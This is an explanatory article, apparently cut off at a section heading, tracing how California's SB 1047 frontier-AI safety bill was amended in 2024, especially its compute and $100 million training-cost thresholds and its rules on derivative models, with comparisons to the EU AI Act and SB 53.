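# Amendments to California's SB 1047 between March and July 2024

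## What SB 1047 proposed and the eight amended versions of March to July 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. These companies would have had to examine whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and withhold it from the public if an unreasonable danger remained. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February. Between 20 March and 3 July, he and four legislative committees amended it eight times, changing which models it covered, what their developers had to show and who would supervise them.

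In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside organisations that propose it and campaign for it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security California Action came to the bill through its interest in competition policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing on 2 April, includes the group's complaint that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control both the computing power and the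 large models that smaller firms need.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, heading a coalition of trade associations that included TechNet and the Software and Information Industry Association. After the April hearing, CalChamber (2024) called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. In its letter to the committee, the coalition added that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already working on testing guidelines for large models, so a separate Californian set would burden developers with little gain in safety. Chamber of Progress, another technology-industry group, told the committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee's staff rejected that, pointing to industry leaders and researchers who had publicly warned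 of the same threats. Meta also opposed the bill. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

Wiener responded to concerns about innovation by saying that the duties fell on a handful of developers, whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties. Whether he was right depended on how the bill defined the models it covered.

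### Training compute and the models covered

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights using a large amount of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The bill called a model a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

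Wiener estimated that training the largest models of early 2024 had taken about 10^25 operations, so the bill's threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had used. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting requirements. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener justified the threshold by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, but its performance on any single task is harder to predict. He said safety tests of existing models had found warning signs of dangerous abilities but not the abilities themselves, and that only testing could rule them out in a model ten times larger.

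The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued in its letter that size was a poor measure of risk, because a small model built for malicious ends could be more dangerous than a large one developed responsibly. It also argued that any fixed number would be out of date within a year. The March text partly addressed the second objection by also covering models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. This made the threshold less likely to become outdated but also vaguer, because the bill did not settle who would choose the benchmarks for the comparison. The supporters' only real answer to the first objection was that the threshold was meant to trigger testing, and that a developer whose model proved harmless could escape most of the duties.

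Fine-tuning and open-weight release complicate any rule about "a model". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights and usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Open-weight release means that a developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model. The bill and most of its critics called such models "open-source". The staff of the Assembly's privacy committee later described the trade-off that outside experts can inspect such a model but bad actors can alter it. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can monitor how people use it and switch it off, but a company that releases the weights can't do this for other people's copies. Start-ups and academics who would never train a covered model themselves therefore still cared about the duties on those who did. The spring texts called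 a copy or modification a "derivative model" and exempted it from most duties.

### What the 20 March text required of a developer

Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability", or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to create or use weapons of mass destruction in a way that causes mass casualties, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take account of all "covered guidance", which ranged from NIST documents to industry best practice. If it made the determination, it certified the basis for it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the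 Frontier Model Division.

A developer that could not make the finding was still free to train. It first had to put a list of safeguards in place:

- cybersecurity protections against theft of the weights, misuse and unsafe modification;
- the ability to carry out a full shutdown;
- all the covered guidance;
- a written safety and security protocol, setting out the tests it would run, with a copy to the Frontier Model Division;
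- named senior staff to see that employees followed the protocol, with audits as appropriate.

Training could not begin if, even then, an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The Judiciary Committee's staff expected most developers to be unable to make a positive determination before training. If they were right, most developers would have had to follow the list of safeguards instead of using the early exemption.

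After training, a developer without a positive determination had to test the model as its protocol prescribed and decide again. If the results supported a positive determination, the developer sent the Division a certification with its methods and results. A developer that had wrongly cleared a model in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A developer lost the benefit of its determination if it had ignored risks that other developers or the federal AI safety institute had identified by the time of release.

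**Before release**, a developer whose model still had no positive determination had to take reasonable steps to stop people from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, or from building a derivative model that caused such harm. It also had to impose reasonable requirements on those who built derivatives and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions to the model and the user responsible. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. This stage was the hardest for open-weight developers because they had to take precautions against what strangers might later do with a copy.

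Each year after that, the developer had to review its protocol and send the Division a certificate of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had to review its safeguards periodically as models grew more capable. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of the weights, within 72 hours.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days. Developers and cluster operators had to publish uniform prices, a provision that Economic Security California Action defended as protection for small firms. The bill protected employees from retaliation if they reported violations to the Attorney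 General, who could sue for penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. It also required the state's Department of Technology to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, a provision that even Chamber of Progress praised.

### How California amends a bill

A new bill in the California Senate goes to one or more policy committees, then to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money, and then to a vote of the full Senate. The Assembly then repeats the process. *California Senate Bill 1047*, the tracking site BillSponsor's copy of the official action history, records SB 1047 passing through three Senate committees and reaching its third Assembly committee by 3 July.

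Changes enter a bill's text in two ways. An author may send new wording to the committee that holds the bill, usually before a hearing, and the house adopts it without a committee vote on its merits. The action history marks these changes as "author's amendments". A committee may also pass the bill on condition that the text changes, and the record then reads "do pass as amended". Four of the eight amended versions of SB 1047 came from author's amendments and four from committee amendments. These labels don't reliably show where an idea came from, because an author may file a change that an opponent demanded or help write a committee's amendment.

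After each round of amendments, the Legislature reprints the whole bill, and the newest printing, called the "bill in print", is the text that the next committee debates. Official printings mark changes from the previous printing, with deleted words struck through and added words in italics. Many stored copies have lost both kinds of marking. In one such copy of the 16 April printing of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer "shall may determine" whether its model qualifies for an exemption. The amendment replaced "shall" with "may", which turned a duty into an option. Anyone who quotes such a copy without checking it against the neighbouring versions can easily attribute to the bill a sentence it never contained.

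Committee analyses are the other main record. Before a hearing, committee staff summarise the bill, quote letters from both sides and often explain the changes they want. The dates in these analyses need some care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, lists the 5 June version in its heading, but its summary describes the bill with the committee's proposed amendments, which was printed on 20 June.

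### The eight versions

| Version (2024) | Occasion | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Author's amendments before the Senate Judiciary hearing | First revision of the introduced bill; the words "in 2024" stayed in the definition of a covered model by mistake |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee amendments (9–0 on 2 April) | New definition of artificial intelligence |
| 16 April | Author's amendments before the Senate Governmental Organization hearing | "Positive safety determination" became "limited duty exemption", and seeking it became optional; shorter list of guidance for developers to follow |
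| 30 April | Author's amendments before the Senate Appropriations hearing | No change to the definition of a covered model or to the terms of the exemption |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee amendments (5–0 on 16 May) | Covered models and the exemption again unchanged; Senator Rubio a coauthor by this version |
| 5 June | Author's amendments before the first Assembly hearing | $100 million cost condition added and similar-performance test deleted; "reasonable assurance" as the standard of proof; heavy fine-tuning no longer counted as making a derivative |
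| 20 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amendments (8–0 on 18 June) | Limited duty exemption removed; new board over the Frontier Model Division; Division able to change the compute thresholds from 2027; outside audits from 2028 |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee amendments (9–1 on 2 July) | Revised enforcement and whistleblower provisions |

The April changes were modest, and the record documents their causes unevenly. The reason for the new definition of artificial intelligence on 8 April is clear. The March text described a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", while the new text described an "engineered or machine-based system" that "may operate" with varying levels of autonomy. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed the new definition in its analysis and explained that it wanted the dozens of AI bills moving through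 the Legislature to share one definition. It had worked out the wording with a variety of stakeholders, including Wiener, and had borrowed from NIST and international definitions. The change did not require pressure from critics of SB 1047, and it made little difference to which models the bill covered.

The similar-performance test contained a stray "in 2024", which tied the comparison to what 10^26 operations could achieve in that year. According to the committee's analysis, the words were left over from the drafting of the earlier amendments, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. However, they were still in the 16 April text and disappeared only on 5 June, when Wiener deleted the whole test. An author's commitment in a committee analysis is therefore good evidence of intent, but readers still need the next version of the bill to confirm the change.

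Up to 8 April, the bill's "covered guidance" had three parts: guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division; industry best practice and standards that academic or nonprofit experts commonly recognised; and the standards of standard-setting organisations. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that nobody could tell what would count as "industry best practices" or as a standard-setting organisation. Wiener answered that the wording was deliberately open because the field was still developing, but the committee's staff found it arguably too vague and recorded his commitment to keep working on it. Two weeks later, the 16 April text dropped the standard-setting organisations and the academic and nonprofit experts, and limited the remaining guidance to what was relevant to the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. Industry best practice stayed on the list, although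 the coalition had also called it unclear. The change carried out Wiener's commitment, but it is impossible to say whether the coalition's letter or the staff's own reading prompted that commitment, since both raised the same problem at the same hearing.

The next two rounds of amendments did not change the bill's central provisions, the definition of a covered model and the terms of the exemption, from the 16 April version. On 6 May the Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file, where it holds bills with significant costs and later decides them together. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) for 16 May list the bill among several hundred measures and give only the result, "Do pass as amended (5/0)".

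On 21 May the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. That version had no cost condition, still included the similar-performance test and centred on the exemption. All three features changed within a month.

By June the bill had attracted far more attention. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of "commentary, consternation, and misconception" around it, and in their opening pages its staff denied that SB 1047 would create a licensing regime or put a kill switch into models that people download. Wiener amended the bill on 5 June, before the committee's hearing. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a MultiState newsletter on state AI legislation, reported that the amendments were meant to address industry groups' concerns. This is consistent with the amendments, most of which narrowed the bill or made its limits easier to predict, but the newsletter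 does not link specific changes to specific critics.

The committee's own amendments two weeks later increased developers' obligations by requiring outside audits and removing the exemption. They also tidied the bill's language and scope. On penalties and whistleblowers, the committee secured only commitments from Wiener to do further work, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments, in print on 3 July, addressed both. The definition of a covered model had settled by then. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted it in a summary for clients that month, with both the 10^26 threshold and the $100 million cost.

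Further amendments in August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from a developer's duties, and removed the criminal penalty for perjury and the Frontier Model Division, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner.

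## The $100 million training-cost condition

Until 5 June 2024, SB 1047 could cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if it met the similar-performance test. A model met the test if its developer had used enough training compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The test compared models on the benchmarks (standard collections of test questions and tasks) that researchers commonly used for the most advanced general-purpose models.

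On 5 June Wiener deleted this test and added a cost condition. A newly trained model now counted as covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing power would cost more than $100 million. Most of the public argument was about the cost condition. By the end of 2026, though, losing the test looked worse for anyone who wanted the bill to keep up with the technology.

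### The similar-performance test

Better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training procedures let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. If such improvements halved the compute needed every year, performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2025 and about 1.6 × 10^24 by 2030. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer cover all models as capable as the ones that had worried lawmakers. The similar-performance test kept the required level of performance fixed, so it would still cover those models even if they used less compute.

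The compute needed to match the 2024 standard could have fallen greatly. Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a March 2024 report for the think tank CNAS that the Senate committee's staff quoted, estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers might train models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Better algorithms would make that equivalent to about a million times GPT-4's compute, so algorithms alone would contribute a further factor of roughly 1,000. If that forecast held, a model trained with about 10^23 operations could eventually have matched the 2024 standard and come under the bill.

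The words "in 2024" fixed the test's point of comparison at what 10^26 operations could produce that year. Without them, the test would have compared models with whatever 10^26 operations could produce at the time of the comparison. That standard rises as methods improve, so the test would have added little to the plain threshold.

The stray "in 2024" that Wiener had agreed to remove was in the plain 10^26 threshold, not in the similar-performance test, as stated earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis places it in paragraph (f)(1), which is the plain threshold in the text that Wiener struck out on 5 June. That paragraph no longer contains the words, so Wiener had kept his promise before June. The similar-performance test, in paragraph (2), still contains them. A court could have read "10^26 operations in 2024" as covering only models trained in that year, in which case the threshold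 would have stopped applying to new models within months.

### Who could tell which models it covered?

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which predicted that the thresholds would soon be obsolete, also wrote in its April letter that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The two complaints implied opposite changes, and Wiener had left the bill open to both by combining a fixed number with a comparison of performance.

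On 2 April, two months before the amendment, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff accepted the argument about certainty. They found "a lack of clarity" in the definition and asked who would choose the benchmarks. Wiener committed to clarifying how to tell which models the bill would include in future. The bill became the subject of a dispute on social media several weeks later.

A developer also had to know before training whether its model would be covered. It would have had to predict the model's scores and compare them with those of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As late as July, Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had used that many operations, so nobody outside a laboratory could test the reference model. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models, and a large company could probably have made a defensible estimate. A start-up with a handful of engineers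 would have found this harder and been less able to recover from a mistake.

Start-ups had another reason to worry, because the test was certain to reach smaller models over time. MultiState reported a concern that it could eventually "ensnare smaller models" of similar general capability. Developers of open-weight models, who had the most difficulty with the pre-release duties, shared this concern.

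The bill's supporters replied that it would have burdened few of the small models it covered. Under the exemption then in the bill, a developer could clear a new model by showing that it was no more capable than one already known to be harmless. A start-up that reproduced 2024-level performance in 2028 could have pointed to the many older models that had done the same without incident. This is a fair point, but it asked small companies to rely on an exemption that they had to certify under penalty of perjury, and that the Assembly removed two weeks after adding the cost test.

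### What Wiener said about the change

On 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* about a "flurry of posts" on the bill over the previous weeks, some thoughtful and some inaccurate. He acknowledged good-faith concerns that the bill's wording could burden the smaller developers and academics it was supposed to protect, and said he was exploring changes to give them "clarity that they will face no new requirements". He had met people from the open-source community, start-ups and universities since the online attention began. He named the definitions of covered model and derivative model as ones he might amend.

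Wiener was already using the $100 million figure, in this letter and elsewhere, to describe the models that the bill covered. Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, also told the Assembly committee in June that models of this size would cost at least $100 million to develop. The amendment made this figure a legal condition. Wiener probably found the change easy to offer because, by his side's account, it excluded nobody the bill was meant to cover.

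Wiener announced the condition at the town hall that the letter had promised. According to *Wiener*, Transformer's news report of the event, he said the definition of a covered model would soon require both 10^26 operations and a training cost of at least $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, and he wanted the bill to be "light touch". Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition was aimed at an "extraordinarily small number of companies".

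Wiener (2024) gave the clearest statement of motive afterwards, on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that his commitment to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups" had motivated several amendments, and gave the $100 million requirement as an example. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, had both campaigned against the bill in June, but Wiener wrote that neither had sent him a detailed proposal. The record therefore supports the claim that worry about start-ups caused the cost condition, on the word of the person who wrote it, but doesn't show that these two firms asked for it.

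The deletion of the similar-performance test is less well explained. Neither the report of the town hall nor the July letter mentions it. MultiState plausibly presented both changes as a response to critics who feared the bill would reach smaller models. The deletion also made the Senate committee's April question moot. Wiener may have had either reason, or both.

### The wording of 5 June

The new definition in the California Legislature's 5 June printing had these parts:

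- The developer had trained the model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- The cost of "that quantity of computing power" would exceed $100 million.
- The cost was to be worked out from average market prices for cloud computing, meaning computing power rented by the hour from a data-centre company.
- The developer would make this assessment itself, reasonably, as of the time of training.
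- From 1 January 2026, the dollar figure would rise each year with California's consumer price index.

The condition was based on the market value of the computing, not what the developer paid. A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a large discount might spend $70 million on a run that would cost others $110 million, and the bill would still cover the model. Wiener simplified this in his letter of 1 July when he wrote of a developer that "must spend at least $100 million". Using the market value made the condition harder to evade through accounting or favourable contracts between related companies.

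The wording also resolved part of an objection from Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked whether training costs included buying data, paying researchers, earlier training runs, the human feedback that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour, or the cost of somebody else's model that a company had fine-tuned. Data and salaries were clearly excluded, since the wording covered only the cost of computing power. The treatment of earlier runs was less clear. Developers usually make many trial runs and sometimes restart a failed one, and the definition did not explain which of these counted towards the quantity of computing power used "to train" the model.

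Midha's other argument, published on 19 June, was true of the similar-performance test, but Wiener had deleted that test two weeks earlier. Midha wrote that as algorithms improved, models using far less than 10^26 operations would match the performance of the largest models of 2024, so the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover start-ups. Under the new definition, better algorithms could only take models out of the bill, because a developer needed fewer operations for the same result.

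On 20 June, the Assembly's privacy committee changed the date of the prices used to calculate training cost from "the time of training" to "the start of training". A large training run lasts months, and prices can change during that time. With prices fixed at the start, a developer could determine whether a model would meet the $100 million condition before committing to the run.

### How the threshold moved with the price of computing

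Because a model had to meet both conditions, the effective threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million would buy at market prices. The cost condition would have no effect until the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million. After that, every further fall in price would raise the threshold.

| Market price of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective threshold |
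|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| $25 million | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| $10 million | 10^27 | 10^27 |

If the price of computing power halved, a training run would need twice as much of it to cost $100 million. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have a much smaller effect than a new generation of chips. At 3 per cent a year, three adjustments would raise the $100 million threshold to about $109 million.

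The estimated cost of training a model with 10^26 operations in 2024 depended on the assumptions. In March, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put it at $69.4 million, against the $100 million condition, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed training on Nvidia's H100, then the company's newest chip for training, at 40 per cent of its top speed, which he took as 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Each chip would then perform 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching 10^26 would take 34.7 million chip-hours. He priced these at $2 each, a rate that assumed a bulk discount.

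The same calculation for the A100, Nvidia's previous chip, gave $119 million at $0.80 an hour. Clark then suggested multiplying by 1.5 to allow for bugs, failed hardware and other mishaps, which brought the H100 figure to $104 million.

Even these estimates were on the low side. The H100 speed in Clark's calculation is for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Many developers trained with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes about half as fast. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, that doubles the cost to about $139 million, before any allowance for mishaps. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would have taken about 81 million hours and cost about $162 million at Clark's price of $2 an hour.

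A reasonable developer in the summer of 2024 could have put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million to $160 million, and the law would have let it choose a defensible figure. For example, the computing for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations was worth $83 million at Clark's lower price, which left the model outside the bill, but $143 million at his A100 price, which put it over the $100 million threshold. This uncertainty mattered to a few companies near the threshold. A start-up spending $5 million could ignore it, and in that respect the new wording gave small firms a certainty that the similar-performance test could not.

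### Did the change weaken the bill?

Some of the bill's supporters thought the new condition weakened it. In his commentary *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the new definition "The Big Flip" and objected above all to the word "and", which required a model to meet both the 10^26-operation threshold and the $100 million one. He reported Clark's estimates of the training cost as $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, slightly below the $119 million that Clark had published for that chip. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024, and noted that Clark foresaw a further large reduction from Nvidia's next chips. After that, he argued, only the $100 million threshold would matter, and the law would grow weaker over time, whereas under the old definition it would have grown stricter.

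The argument is correct about the direction, and the effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms would have compounded. Suppose the price of computing halves, and better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given performance. A developer could then train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered, and that model would perform as well as one that once took 4 × 10^26. Under the old definition, the most capable model outside the bill would have stayed at the level that 10^26 operations reached in 2024.

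Mowshowitz nevertheless doubted that much would change in practice. He expected the largest developers to spend far more than $100 million, so the bill would still cover the most capable models. A company just under the threshold would be following others that had already trained something bigger, and could have used the exemption anyway. He conceded that after the change nobody could seriously claim the bill affected academics or small businesses, and that a company spending $100 million on computing for a single model could hardly call itself small.

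Wiener's side replied, in essence, that this certainty was worth having. MultiState quoted him as saying that the bill put guardrails on the best-resourced developers while "leaving startups free to innovate without any new burdens". The cost condition was well drafted for that purpose, but it did much less to win over opponents. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the Assembly committee in June that it was still concerned about the effect on start-ups and that the bill made the AI business "too risky in California". Critics also kept calling the compute threshold arbitrary. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, quoted Ben Horowitz, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, asking what would happen if 10^26 operations were what it took to "cure cancer". The bill did not forbid a model of that size, but he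 objected to regulating models by size at all, and setting a dollar figure could not resolve that objection.

Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee presented the cost condition as a guarantee that only a future act of the Legislature could change. Their amendments would let the state's new regulator change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million figure. The staff acknowledged that lawmakers might have to change that figure themselves if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harms.

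### The European threshold

The European Union had chosen a compute threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, test it, report serious incidents, keep it secure and disclose its energy use.

Clark estimated that 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would cost about $10.4 million, including the allowance for mishaps, far less than California's $100 million. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent $10 million, probably including the French start-up Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. The cost condition would have widened the gap between the two thresholds as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $25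 million, California's effective threshold would have been 4 × 10^26 operations, forty times the EU's.

The Assembly committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. But they found it "not unthinkable" that, as training data and model designs improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be able to. They also considered that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when other models had used a thousand times as many operations.

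### Models below the threshold in 2026

Some evidence about which error came first appeared two and a half years later, on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer. These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes training after a model's initial training on text, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A reader there, Vladimir Nesov, observed that since Kaplan wrote only "most", Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and guessed that they had.

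SB 1047's definition of 5 June would not have covered these models, regardless of their cost, because they were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The deleted test might have covered them. A frontier model in 2026 performs at least as well as any model that 10^26 operations could have produced with 2024 methods, and much better on most benchmarks. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it very hard to argue that such a model was not covered. It could still have sought the exemption, but comparing the model with older, harmless ones would not have helped, because it was more capable than any of them.

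The cost condition would have mattered if SB 1047 had become law with its June text and the regulator had responded in 2027 by lowering the compute threshold to the European 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would then have met the compute threshold. But its computing would have cost only about $35 million, even at Clark's H100 price from 2024, so the law would not have covered it until the Legislature lowered the $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz's prediction that the largest developers would spend more than $100 million was reasonable, but it assumed that the most capable models would also be the most expensive. For at least one leading developer, that was often untrue in 2026.

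The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models. He said the rule had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wanted regulation to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

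That last suggestion leaves open who chooses the measure, a question the Senate committee asked in 2024. One option is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A regulator could apply such a number more easily than an open-ended reference to common benchmarks. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

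### Revenue in place of training cost

California's next attempt, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition. The law, which Wiener also wrote and which has been in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its requirements depend on the developer's revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model. A developer with less revenue publishes a shorter report about its model. Both must report critical safety incidents.

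The motive was the same as in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in an earlier analysis that the revenue test, then set at $100 million, was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Lawmakers raised the threshold to $500 million in the final weeks of the session in response to opposition.

Revenue and training-cost thresholds cover different companies. A firm with $2 billion in revenue might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a market price of $60 million. SB 1047's June definition would have excluded that model, while SB 53 imposes its full duties on the firm. A new company with $20 million in revenue might spend $300 million of its investors' money on a single model. SB 1047 would have treated it like any other large developer, but SB 53 requires little more than the shorter report and notice of incidents. Revenue is a practical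 measure because accountants already calculate it and it doesn't change when Nvidia releases a new chip. However, it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and a well-funded laboratory can do years of advanced work before it earns much.

New York also set a revenue threshold. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

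SB 53's revenue test determines which companies have the heavier duties, but it does not extend the law to models below the compute threshold. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, regardless of Anthropic's revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of general-purpose models below the compute threshold among the late changes that narrowed the bill. Another change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

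LawAI, a legal research institute, had warned about this in comments on the draft report of the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. It argued that any threshold would in time cover too much, too little, or both, and that lawmakers would probably leave out a means of updating it unless somebody championed one. SB 53 includes a modest one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions, but it can't change them itself.

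## Derivative and fine-tuned models

The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million determined when a newly trained model came under SB 1047. But most people who work with large models download a finished one, such as Meta's Llama, and fine-tune it or build software around it instead of training one from scratch. The bill therefore also needed a rule for when responsibility for a modified copy passed from the original developer to the modifier. The spring versions had no such rule. On 5 June, Wiener set the threshold at 25 per cent of the original training compute, and two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee replaced it with a fixed number of operations.

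### The spring definition

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined derivative models to include any "modified or unmodified copy" of another model and any combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. A modified model was therefore a derivative regardless of the amount of retraining, whether a hobbyist had fine-tuned it for an afternoon or a company had started from published weights and trained them with ten times the original compute.

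The duties before training applied only to covered models that were not derivatives, so neither the hobbyist nor the company had any. The original developer had these duties, and its precautions before release had to cover derivatives too. It also had to consider abilities that would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring them out, because the definition of a hazardous capability included them.

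This arrangement was sensible for light fine-tuning, since a model fine-tuned with a millionth of its original compute is almost entirely the original developer's work. It made much less sense for heavy retraining. If a laboratory published a model trained with 10^26 operations and a rival trained it with a further 10^27, the rival would have done about 91 per cent of the training. The rival's model would still have been a derivative, and the first laboratory would have been expected to guard against what that model could do. Mowshowitz considered this the biggest problem with the earlier text, because anyone who released weights might have become fully liable for "future unrelated models" that others trained on top of them.

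The wording also left a loophole for large developers, because it defined a derivative as a copy of any AI model, whether or not the original was covered. A company could have downloaded a small open-weight model and trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations. The result would not have been "entirely independently trained", so on a literal reading nobody would have had to meet the pre-training duties for one of the largest models in the world. A court might have rejected that reading, but little in the text would have supported a different one.

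### The objections

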